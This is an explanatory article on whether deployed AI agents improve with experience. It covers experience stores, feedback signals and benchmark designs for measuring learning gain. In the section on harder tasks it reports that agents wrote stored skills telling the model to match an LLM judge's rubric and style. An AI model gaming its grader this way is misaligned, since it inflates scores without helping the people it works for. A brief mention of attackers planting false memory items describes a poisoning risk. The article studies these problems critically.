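# Do deployed AI agents improve with experience? Measuring their learning curves, and detecting stagnation and drift

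## How an agent learns from its own past tasks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools and reading the results. A coding agent, for example, opens files, edits them and runs the tests, while an office assistant looks up an employee, attaches a receipt and files an expense claim. The model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, the surrounding program and prompts that give it instructions, execute its tool calls, return the results and end the attempt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair of the model's weights, θ, and a scaffold, Σ, which holds the prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and either part can change after release.

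Each attempt at a task leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions, its observations and the final result. Most agents discard it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, works on it, answers and resets. Every run therefore starts from the same weights and prompt, and, as *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out, a successful run does not change the next one. An agent that processes expense claims this way is no better at its thousandth claim than at its first.

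Some agents keep an experience store, which is everything they retain from past tasks and can use on later ones. With a store, an agent's success rate can change after release even if the model stays the same. The agent's learning curve plots that rate against the number of tasks processed or the size of the store.

### Two expense claims

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for building assistants that automate business tasks. An employee asked the expense assistant to claim a meal and supplied the receipt as an HEIC file, an image format that the claim process did not support. The assistant tried to submit the receipt before converting it and called the submission tool twice, taking 13 steps and 18.5 seconds to finish the job. From this attempt, the memory system extracted a lesson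 that the assistant should convert unsupported receipts before submitting them. Later, a different employee supplied a receipt as a TIFF file. The scaffold retrieved the lesson, and the assistant converted the file to PDF first and submitted once, in 10 steps and 11.4 seconds.

Avoiding the extra submission probably matters more than saving seven seconds, since a repeated call to a finance tool can create a duplicate claim. But the case doesn't measure the lesson's effect, and Jayaram and colleagues call it a single qualitative example and keep it apart from their benchmark measurements. The two claims had different inputs, and they report no run of the second claim without the lesson, so the assistant might have converted the TIFF file anyway. The traces do show the mechanism working, because a lesson written after a claim with an HEIC file was included in the model's prompt for a later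 claim with a TIFF file.

### The learning loop

Learning agents differ in many details, but most go through the same cycle. When a task arrives, the scaffold picks the stored items that seem relevant and puts them in the model's prompt, a step called retrieval. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. Its scaffold embeds the new task, finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.

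The agent then works on the task with the retrieved text in its context. The model can ignore a lesson, since it is just another paragraph of instructions. After the attempt, the agent needs some indication of how it went, and whatever provides this is the feedback signal.

In the last step, a model reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes down what is worth keeping. The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) prompts the model for one to three concise lessons that name specific tool calls or strategies, and rules out vague advice such as "communicate better". Ouyang and colleagues simply append the new items to the store. Other systems merge near-duplicates, and some clean up the store between sessions.

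Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, give the loop a compact notation. Tasks q₁, q₂ and so on arrive one at a time; their ordered sequence is the task stream. Sₜ is the experience store after task number t, and the agent begins with an empty one, S₀ = ∅. On task qₜ the agent works with the store as the earlier tasks left it, Sₜ₋₁. It produces a history hₜ of actions and observations and a final answer yₜ, and it receives feedback rₜ. The trajectory bundles these together, τₜ = (qₜ, hₜ, yₜ, rₜ), and the update rule is

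Sₜ = EVOLVE(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where EVOLVE stands for whatever procedure writes, merges or deletes items.

Because the agent attempts qₜ with Sₜ₋₁, lessons from that task cannot affect its result on it, and successive results can be plotted directly as a learning curve. The result does depend on all the earlier tasks and their order, which is why Yan and colleagues run their streams in three different shuffled orders. Since τₜ includes rₜ, a mistaken verdict on one task can affect what the agent stores, and the resulting item stays available to every later task until EVOLVE removes it.

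### What the store can hold

The early systems kept very little. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task, usually with no more than three reflections in memory. ExpeL (2024) extracted written insights from a set of training tasks and applied them to other tasks. Agent Workflow Memory turned past trajectories into reusable workflows for new sessions. Later systems also draw lessons from failures and let their memory grow over a long stream of tasks. They differ most visibly in the form in which they store these lessons.

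The most literal kind of memory stores whole trajectories, so retrieval shows the model a complete earlier attempt. This preserves every detail, but trajectories are long, and *SKILL0* (2026) describes them as redundant and noisy. The record of the HEIC claim would include an employee number, a café and a date that no later claim needs.

A lesson, also called an insight, guideline or memory item, keeps only the advice from a past task. In ReasoningBank, each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a body, and it may come from a success or a failure. In *ReasoningBank*, Google's plain-language account of the system, Yan and Lee (2026) contrast two things an agent might learn from browsing a web shop. One is simply to click the "Load More" button. The other, which it learns only from a failed attempt, is to check the current page identifier before loading more results, so that it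 doesn't get stuck in an endless scroll.

Workflows and skills store procedures. A workflow is a sequence of steps abstracted from earlier runs. A skill, as *Trace2Skill* (2026) defines it, is a human-readable folder containing a main document of instructions along with scripts or reference files. In products such as Claude Code, the model first sees a skill's name and description, and opens the rest only when the skill applies. Skills can also consist of code that the agent executes. *SkillBrew* (2026) credits Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, with introducing growing libraries of executable skills to language-model agents. Stored code spares the model from working out a procedure again, but a bad executable skill is more harmful than a bad lesson. Ding and colleagues distinguish lessons, which are advisory, from executable skills, which act on the world through tools as soon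 as the agent calls them.

A playbook is a growing collection of lessons kept in the prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one, ACE, made of bullet points. Each bullet has an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. After each task, a model proposes a few new or corrected bullets, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

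Ouyang and colleagues compared several of these forms on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded on 40.5% of tasks without memory, 42.1% with whole trajectories, 44.1% with workflows and 48.8% with ReasoningBank's lessons. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did slightly worse with workflows (40.8%) than without memory (41.7%), and best with lessons (46.3%). The form of the store probably does affect performance, but the ranking deserves some caution because the models date from 2025 and the comparison comes from ReasoningBank's own designers.

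### Changing the store or changing the weights

An agent's developer could instead change θ by training the model further on the agent's own successful runs. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower but more stable, because the new ability becomes part of the model and carries over to many kinds of task. The model also does not have to retrieve the right lesson from among two hundred, and the prompt stays short.

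The drawbacks of fine-tuning on successful runs are mostly practical. It needs rounds of training, ties the result to one model, and is hard to inspect or undo, according to *Learning by Doing*. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a country's current head of state. Correcting this fact in the weights takes retraining or a specialised edit, either of which may disturb other abilities, whereas in an experience store someone can find the sentence and change it.

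Text retrieved from an external store takes up room in the prompt. Ren and colleagues add that moving what the agent learns into prompts and memory does not end forgetting, and that it creates new ways to fail, such as an attacker planting false items in the memory. But an external store also makes it easier to measure learning. Emptying it restores the original agent, provided that the rest of the scaffold has stayed the same, so the agent can be tested with and without what it has stored.

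### Where the verdict comes from

The best feedback signal is an authoritative check, a test or evaluator that can determine whether the outcome is right. Jayaram and colleagues ran their benchmark experiments on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications such as email and payments. They took each task's success or failure from the benchmark's evaluator, never from the model's own report. They note that production logs rarely provide such a signal.

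A deployed agent nearly always gets messages from its environment, such as an error code, a rejected form, or a program that runs or crashes. These messages are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but they don't fully show whether the agent did the task correctly. A payment can go through without an error and still go to the wrong person. On AppWorld, such messages helped nearly as much as correct solutions. Using DeepSeek-V3.1 and a set of training tasks, Zhang and colleagues raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when ACE had access to the correct solutions while building its playbook, and to 57.2% when it had to rely on signals such as whether its code ran.

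Users also react by correcting the agent, repeating a request, complaining, or saying nothing. Silence may mean that the task went well or that the user gave up. An early precedent for relying on users is EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules by hand.

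The remaining option is self-judgement, where a model reads the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded. This is always available, but it makes mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 72.7% of attempts correctly on WebArena's shopping tasks. When they simulated judges of varying accuracy, the agent's success rate was similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with perfect verdicts. So a store can apparently tolerate a fair number of wrong verdicts, at least on these tasks.

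ACE can make a model worse when it lacks reliable feedback. In FiNER, a benchmark in which the model labels entries in financial documents, the environment gives no signal when a label is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% there without a playbook. When ACE learned from the stream of test tasks and saw the correct answer after each one, the score rose to 76.7%. Without the correct answers, it fell to 67.3%, which is lower than with no playbook. The learning procedure was the same in both runs, and only the feedback rₜ differed.

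### Improvement, plateau, decline

A learning curve can rise, as it did when Ouyang and colleagues ran agents on WebArena's site-administration tasks. The agent with ReasoningBank reached a higher cumulative success rate than the agent without memory.

An agent's performance can also plateau, meaning that it stops improving although better performance is possible. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) proposes an explanation for many plateaus, based on experiments with seven methods and six models. The methods generate candidate changes to an agent's prompts, skills or memories and keep those that score higher. Some candidates were helpful, but the scores were so noisy that selection was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones.

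The curve can also fall. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skills without any task, run or verdict to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten skills had lost an average of 15 points on the SkillsBench benchmark. This setting is extreme, since a working agent normally gets some feedback, but it shows that rewriting alone can do damage.

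An agent's accuracy can also fall suddenly. Zhang and colleagues followed an agent on AppWorld that used a memory system called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrote the entire memory store after every task. At step 60 the store held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model condensed the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model achieved without a store.

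## Choosing the tasks for a test of learning

Whether an agent's learning curve rises, flattens or falls depends partly on the tasks it gets. An agent that files expense claims all day can apply much of what it learns from one claim to the next, but a hundred unrelated puzzles may give it nothing to reuse. The designer of a task stream must decide how many kinds of work to include, what order they come in, whether the tasks get harder, how long the stream runs and what feedback the agent gets on its results. Each choice can change the gain, which is the agent's score with its experience store minus its score on the same tasks in a memoryless run, where every task starts with an empty store.

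### How much the tasks have in common

StreamBench, from 2024, is an early example of a test built on a stream. It gives a language model a long series of questions, and the only feedback after each answer is whether it was right. The questions include turning English into database queries, finding facts spread over several passages, diagnosing synthetic patients and writing short Python programs. One of its learning methods, Self-StreamICL, stores the questions the model got right and shows the model those most similar to each new question as worked examples.

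Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter by the Moment*, reran this method on seven models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on the diagnosis questions rose from 69.0% to 89.5%, while the score on Python programming fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. The model, method and kind of feedback were the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how often similar questions recur. Every diagnosis comes from the same list of 49 conditions, so after a few hundred patients the store holds a similar case for most new ones. The programming tasks cover seven software libraries, and a correct solution to one task probably doesn't help much with another. With Llama 4 Scout, the stored examples even lowered the Python score, from 32.6% to 18.4%.

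The StreamBench questions that Chang and colleagues used each call for a single answer. LifelongAgentBench (2025) is closer to agents' work, with tasks in databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe these tasks as interdependent and grounded in shared skills, so that what an agent learns on one can transfer to another. Both benchmarks test agents on one or a few kinds of work at a time, but many deployed agents have to handle a wider mix.

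### One domain or several

Yan and colleagues tested what happens when an agent faces more kinds of work. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks: AppWorld, BFCL (calling software functions correctly over several turns), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents), HLE (expert-level academic questions), SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and Tau2 (customer service for a telecom company, with a simulated customer). They arranged the same 300 tasks in three ways. In separate streams, each benchmark had its own agent and store. In sequence, a single agent worked through the benchmarks one after another and kept its store throughout. In the mixed stream, tasks from all six benchmarks arrived in shuffled order.

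The agents learned from what happened when their actions ran and from their own judgement of the result, without seeing correct answers or a benchmark's grading. Yan and colleagues combined three models with five learning methods: ACE; ReasoningBank; A-Mem, which keeps notes and links related ones; AutoSkill, which extracts reusable skills and revises them; and a method they call Harness, which rewrites the system prompt, the skills and the memory together. They ran each combination in three shuffled orders, giving 45 runs per arrangement.

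The average gains were small, at 1.37 percentage points in separate streams, 0.75 in sequence and 0.90 in the mixed stream. On 300 tasks, 1.37 points is about four extra successes. In separate streams, 11 of the 45 runs scored below the memoryless baseline, as did 16 in sequence and 17 in the mixed stream. The gains also differed widely between models and methods.

| Average gain (percentage points) | Separate streams | Domains in sequence | Domains mixed |
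|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

GPT-5.4's average score fell with memory in all three arrangements. Gemini gained more than Claude, although Claude scored higher without memory (63.9% against 56.6%). Yan and colleagues suggest that a model that fails often fills its memory with poor lessons, while one that already solves most tasks has less left to gain. This is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. GPT-5.4 was also the weakest of the three partly because of this particular set-up. Without memory it answered 2% of the HLE questions correctly, compared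 with Gemini's 52%, and Yan and colleagues warn that a different scaffold or choice of benchmarks might reorder the models.

GPT-5.4 showed a loss on average, but all 15 of its combinations of method and arrangement scored above the memoryless run on HLE and below it on AppWorld. A tester who had chosen only one of these benchmarks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the agent does on the other.

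Mixing domains affects some methods more than others. ACE keeps its whole playbook in the prompt, so in a mixed stream a model that is repairing software also reads advice about telecom customers and academic questions. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill retrieve only items that resemble the current task, which should exclude most irrelevant advice, and all three did best in the mixed stream. ACE's scores also dropped more for models with larger playbooks, which fits the explanation that irrelevant advice lowers scores. By the end of the mixed stream, Claude's playbook held 1,251 bullets, and its ACE score was 5.1 points lower than in separate streams. GPT-5.4 had 552 bullets and a drop of 4.7 points, and Gemini had 209 bullets and a drop of 0.8 points.

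Clutter can't be the whole explanation, though, because ACE kept a gain of 2.26 points when the domains came in sequence. The playbook should be about equally cluttered in sequence and in the mixed stream, since in both a task comes on average after about 25 tasks from its own domain and 125 from other domains. Perhaps the model edits its playbook better when it gets one kind of task at a time. Some of the gap may also be chance. Harness, which writes into the prompt too, did worse in sequence than in the mixed stream.

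No method was best for every model. A-Mem had the highest average of the five on GPT-5.4 and the lowest on Gemini. Costs varied even more. Compared with running the same model without memory, A-Mem raised GPT-5.4's cost per task almost sixfold, while ReasoningBank cut Gemini's to 64%. These cost figures come from a single set of runs, but they are a good reason to test the exact combination of model and method that will be deployed.

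### The order of the tasks

Reordering the same tasks can change the success rate by far more than any of the average gains. Yan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with A-Mem on the 50 Tau2 tasks in three orders, each as a separate stream, and it succeeded on 12%, 54% and 84% of them. The average is 50%, the same as GPT-5.4 scored without memory. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the memory had no effect, but a test with only one order could have found a large loss, a small gain or a large gain.

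Averaging over all models and methods makes the results less variable, but not enough to rank the arrangements with confidence. In separate streams, the average gain was about 1.1 points in one order, 0.7 in another and 2.3 in the third, while the largest difference between arrangements is only 0.6 points.

Some of this spread comes from chance rather than the order. AppWorld always comes first when the domains run in sequence, so the agent starts it with the same empty store and gets the same tasks in the same order as in a separate stream. The two scores should therefore differ only by chance. In one of the three orders, Gemini with Harness scored 36.0% in the separate stream and 43.0% in the sequence. Since runs of an identical set-up can evidently differ this much, a test with one run per order can't show how much of a difference the order made.

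Yan and colleagues also kept the domains in a fixed order, starting with AppWorld and ending with Tau2. Their results therefore can't show whether earlier learning hurts Tau2's customer-service tasks in particular or would hurt any domain placed last.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of order in *LifeMem*, where keeping similar tasks together worked better. They built a memory from about 12,500 existing trajectories in ten environments and tested the agent on separate tasks. When trajectories of the same kind arrived together, GPT-4o-mini averaged 44.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-exp averaged 48.0. When they arrived fully shuffled, the averages fell to 39.6 and 44.3. Holding back shuffled trajectories until five of the same kind could be added together recovered 45% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for DeepSeek.

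This doesn't really contradict AgentStream, where mixing had an advantage of only 0.15 points over sequence. The agent in Qiu and colleagues' experiment learned from trajectories that already existed, so the order could affect only how the memory sorted them. In a live stream, the order also affects how well the agent performs, and so what there is to store. Qiu and colleagues' grouped stream also ran roughly from easy to hard within each kind of work, so shuffling removed both the grouping and the progression. Still, the small groups are a practical idea, because the operator of a deployed agent can choose when the agent updates its store, even without control over the order in which users bring their tasks.

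### Tasks that get harder

Putting easy tasks first lets an agent build on what it has learned, but makes the raw learning curve hard to read. If the tasks get harder faster than the agent gets better, its success rate falls even though it is learning. To see the improvement, the tester needs to compare the agent's results with those of a memoryless run on the same tasks.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using five streams of 100 subtasks each, in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. A language model judged whether doing one task would help with another, and an algorithm used these judgements to order the tasks within each level of difficulty. In the finance stream, the agent first reads an amount of cash from a company's accounts. Later it finds a growth rate, then assesses a company's ability to pay its short-term debts,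 and eventually writes a program that calculates the company's cost of capital.

In the sequential runs, the agent keeps its context and a library of skills from one subtask to the next. After each subtask, it receives the evaluator's score and feedback and may write or revise skills. In the independent runs, it starts every subtask with a fresh history and a reset library. The sequential runs scored higher in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain, with an average improvement of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks for which both runs produced valid output, healthcare improved the most, by 0.149 on average, while the other four domains gained between 0.05 and 0.08.

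The design shows that carrying something over from earlier tasks helps, but by itself it can't identify what helps. Guan and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the agent kept its context and the feedback but could not write skills. Across two models and three domains, the average score on tasks with valid output was 0.469 for independent runs, 0.585 with context and feedback alone, and 0.582 with the skill library as well, so the library didn't raise the average. The library tended to help on tasks with one exact answer, but the agent usually did better without it on open-ended tasks.

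Part of the gain may also come from learning what the grader rewards. In a skill for medical questions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the verifier "may use an LLM judge with a rubric" and advised covering several dimensions for that reason. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a finance skill that instructs the agent to match the judge's expected style. Such advice raises the benchmark score but would be of little use to a hospital or a bank.

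The effect of the easy-first order is still unknown, because all the agents worked through the same curated order. Guan and colleagues did compare that order with random ones by counting shared skills. On average, 25.7% of the core skills a task requires had already come up in the five tasks before it, against 20.4% in a random order, so the curriculum brings related tasks only a little closer together. CL-Bench takes a more direct approach to making a stream learnable. According to Guan and colleagues, it builds its sequences around hidden structure that the tasks share.

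The Continual Learning Exam arranges tasks in ladders of five levels, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. Zhao and colleagues had more than 50 professionals write 120 ladders. In one, the agent looks after an old processor design for a chip team. It first works out what has changed in the newest version, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice of defects for customers. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. The agent works through all the ladders in a fixed order and keeps its store from one ladder to the next.

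The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the levels with one submission per level. With feedback after a failure and a second submission, it cleared 47.7% and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. GPT-5.6-Sol, running in Codex, cleared 33.2% under the same conditions. These scores measure how far complete systems get through long, connected professional work, but not how much the systems learned. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would take a matched comparison in which the agent's memory was empty at the start of each ladder, which they didn't run. The improvement from 42.2% to 47.7% doesn't measure that contribution either, because the second set of runs gave the agent both more feedback and another try.

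The trend in results across levels doesn't reliably show whether an agent is learning either. For the median system, the share of surviving ladders falls from 62.5% after level 1 to 8.3% after level 5. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent fails to learn, because the share can never rise and the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. Among the surviving ladders, the median chance of passing the next level rises from 55% to 80%, but this may not reflect learning, because the ladders on which the agent struggles have already dropped out.

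Locked levels also reduce the evidence a test can collect. In the runs with a single submission, even the best system cleared at most one level on 61 of its 120 ladders, so on about half the ladders it had little opportunity to use what it had learned there. But the exam lets a tester start a ladder at a later level with the necessary files supplied. The tester could then compare an agent that did the earlier levels with one that only received their output.

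### Length and feedback

A short stream tends to understate how much a full store helps, because the average includes the early tasks, which the agent attempted with little in memory. If a store adds ten points, but only after the first 40 tasks, the average gain over a stream of 50 tasks is two points. The streams for each domain in AgentStream were 50 tasks long, which may be one reason ReasoningBank gained so much less there than the eight points its designers measured on WebArena with an older Gemini model.

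Longer streams are expensive, and their tasks must run one after another because each starts with the store left by the previous one. Claude Opus 5's run through the Continual Learning Exam with second submissions took 59 hours of working time and cost $721. Yan and colleagues report a cost of $4.04 per task for Gemini without memory, so a single pass through their 300 tasks costs about $1,200. Testing each additional task order or method requires another pass.

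The feedback that the agent sees may matter as much as the length. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 1.2 points on average in AgentStream, where it had to judge its own work, and about six points out of 100 in ContinualSkillBench, where it saw the evaluator's scores. The two tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to feedback, but ACE's results on FiNER also suggest that feedback matters. Many users will give an agent less feedback than StreamBench does, though StreamBench reports only whether an answer is right or wrong. Even in the Continual Learning Exam's runs without diagnostic feedback, the agent finds out whether it passed.

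A test in which the agent sees the evaluator's verdicts is reasonably close to the working conditions of a coding agent whose projects come with reliable test suites. It probably overstates how much an assistant would improve if its only feedback were an occasional complaint.

### A checklist for a realistic stream

1. Start from logs of real requests if there are any, and keep the repeats. Count how often the same kind of task comes back, because that limits what an agent can reuse.
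2. Give the store the same scope that it will have in service. If one store will serve both the finance team and the help desk, mix their tasks in the test, and report each team's results separately.
3. Run the tasks once in the order in which they arrived, then in several shuffled orders. If the work comes in blocks, change the order of the blocks too. Repeat at least one order without changing anything.
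4. Let difficulty vary as it does in the logs. If the stream has to get harder, judge the agent only against a memoryless run on the same tasks.
5. Don't lock later tasks behind earlier ones. Where a task needs files from an earlier task, supply the same files to the memoryless run.
6. Show the agent only the feedback that it will get after release, and keep the evaluator's verdicts for scoring. Read some of the stored lessons to check that they concern the work and not the grader.
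7. Make the stream long enough for the store to reach the size expected in service, and settle the length before looking at any results.
8. Use the model, scaffold and learning method that will go into service, and run the test again when any of them changes.

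## Separating learning from existing ability

A high success rate doesn't show that an agent is learning. A strong model may work out every task from scratch, without needing anything it stored from earlier ones. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, warns that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. A rising success rate is better evidence, but the later tasks may just be easier. Suppose an expense assistant processes 60% of claims correctly in January and 75% in March. It may have learned to handle foreign receipts, or there may have been fewer of them in March.

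### The memoryless run

To find out which it was, the tester has the same agent do the same tasks with an empty store each time. The model, scaffold, tools, step limits and grading all stay as they were. If March's claims were simply easier, the assistant will do better on them in the memoryless run too. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on task number t as

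gₜ = rₜ(with store) − rₜ(without store)

where r is the agent's score on the task. Averaging gₜ over the stream gives the average gain. On a pass-or-fail task, gₜ can only be 1, 0 or −1, and chance alone will sometimes make it 1 or −1, so a single value means little.

Gain can also reveal a weak model that learns well. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa compares a strong model whose scores stay level with a weaker one whose scores climb. The strong model may still earn more points over the whole stream, so a ranking by total score would not show the weaker model's learning.

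A memoryless run is easy to organise because the tasks don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. Lorica recommends comparing cost and the need for human help as well as accuracy. An agent that already solves nearly every task can still learn to solve them in fewer steps.

Some benchmarks use the word "gain" for other comparisons. In *Continual Learning Exam*, it means the benefit of feedback and a second submission.

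### Normalized gain

An agent that scores 0.97 without its store can't improve by more than 0.03, while one that scores 0.60 could improve by 0.40. Normalized gain takes this into account by dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (with store − without store) / (maximum − without store)

A value of 1 means that the store took the agent all the way to the maximum, and 0 means that it made no difference. The measure has a precedent in education research, in Richard Hake's 1998 survey of six thousand physics students. Here are three cases with a maximum score of 1:

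| With store | Without store | Gain | Room for improvement | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The agent in the last row has the highest normalized gain, although its score rose by only one point, or one extra success on a stream of 100 pass-or-fail tasks. If the memoryless run had happened to solve one more task, the normalized gain would have been 0, and with one fewer it would have been 0.50. In the first row, the same changes would only move it to 0.23 or 0.27.

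With a small denominator, luck on one task can decide the result. Losses cause even more trouble, because normalized gain can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A store that lowers a score from 0.97 to 0.90 gives a normalized gain of −2.33, enough to cancel good results on several other streams when they are averaged. Reports of normalized gain should include the two raw scores. Tasks that the agent nearly always solves without its store are a poor choice for this kind of test.

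### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench) to measure gain on six streams, each of which had to meet three conditions. First, the stream must have headroom, meaning that agents start well below the best possible score and can't reach it through general training alone. Second, its tasks must share a hidden structure that the agent isn't told about but can work out. Third, the agent must get informative feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, so that it can learn things from early tasks that help with later ones. Tasks from ordinary benchmarks usually lack the shared structure. Asawa and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem doesn't help much with the second.

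In the database stream, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers where the database records verified purchases can answer a question about them after one query and score 0.93, while an agent that has to search again might need three queries and score 0.80.

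After question 20, the database changes. Electronics get a new price column while the old one stays, and some review dates move into separate columns for year and month. Asawa says in the talk that the agent is told about the migration but has to find out which of its notes are now wrong.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method. The simplest method keeps the agent's full history in its context. Others give the model a notepad, ACE's playbook, or Mem0, which extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex condense their history when it gets too long. Each system went through every stream five times, except Codex, which went through most of them only once.

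Plain history with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average normalized gain, at 25.4%. ACE with GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for all six streams, compared with $18.40 for plain history with the same model. The table shows the gain on each stream for plain history with Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated from the total scores that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Stream | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Leader's normalized gain | Systems that did worse with experience |
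|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% | 0 of 12 |
| Database questions | 40 | Where and how the database stores things | 25% | 0 of 12 |
| Radio spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which channels have a transmitter, even a silent one | 24% | 0 of 12 |
| Software bug fixes | 19 | The layout and tests of two projects | 23% | 4 of 12 |
| Patient survival estimates | 20 | Risk factors that hold across five studies | 7% | 7 of 12 |
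| Poker | 120 | The habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% | 5 of 12 |

The sales forecasts raise the average a lot; without them it would be 16%. Asawa and colleagues describe the leader's gain on the last three streams as minimal. That fits patient survival and poker, but the leader gained about as much on bug fixes as on the database. The other systems were less consistent on bug fixes, and four of them did worse with experience than without it. The agent never sees a score on patient survival, which may be one reason it learned so little there.

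The radio stream separates learning from existing ability most cleanly. All twelve runs without a memory store scored 0.22, presumably because a model without one can report only the transmitters active in the current scan. With a store, scores ranged from 0.22 for ACE to 0.51 for plain history with GPT-5.4, and differences in existing ability can't explain this range.

Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, plain history gained 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained 20.2% at almost the same cost.

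The notepad's average gain is low mostly because the denominator is small on one stream, patient survival. The best achievable score there is only 0.162, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.069 without notes and 0.024 with them, a normalized loss of 48%. The notepad's average gain over the other five streams was 19%.

A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. On patient survival, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of all twelve systems but the highest gain, because its memoryless run was even worse. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues also rank the systems by their scores, using GPT-5.4 without a store as the common zero point. On that scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro with plain history scored −5.6%, worse than GPT-5.4 without a store, even though its gain was 6.2%.

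The baseline is the weakest part of the measurement. Asawa and colleagues did each memoryless run only once, and their error margins for the gains leave out the baseline's uncertainty. In poker, GPT-5.4's memoryless winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) across the four memory methods' baselines. Without memory, the four agents should be nearly identical, so much of the spread is probably luck.

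Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, instead compare all methods with one shared baseline for each model and stream. This changes the result for GPT-5.4 with Mem0 in poker from a loss of 0.14 big blinds per hand to a loss of 0.50, although its score with the memory store is the same. A shared baseline ranks methods more fairly, but the gain then includes the effects of everything else a memory system changes, such as extra instructions in the prompt, as well as the effect of what the agent stored.

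### Keeping old knowledge and adapting to new

When conditions change partway through a stream, an agent can benefit from what it already knows or from adapting quickly. Research on continual learning calls these stability and plasticity. Asawa and colleagues separate them by dividing each stream into phases, such as the questions before and after the database migration, or the hands against one poker opponent. Stability comes from the gain on the first task of each phase, when the agent has only older experience to go on. Plasticity comes from the gain on the remaining tasks. Each part counts in proportion to its share of the tasks:

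stability = share of first tasks × average gain on them / (maximum − average without store)

plasticity = share of remaining tasks × average gain on them / (maximum − average without store)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while plain history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain history, had almost no stability. Nearly all of their gain came from practice within a phase, and they lost much of it when the phase changed.

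The split is rough, though. By this formula, stability on the database stream depends only on the 21st question, because the agent has nothing stored when it answers the first. Even a perfect answer to the 21st would add only about 2.5%. Doing well right after a change is also not quite the same as retaining old knowledge. The poker stream tests retention more directly, because two of the three kinds of opponent return later.

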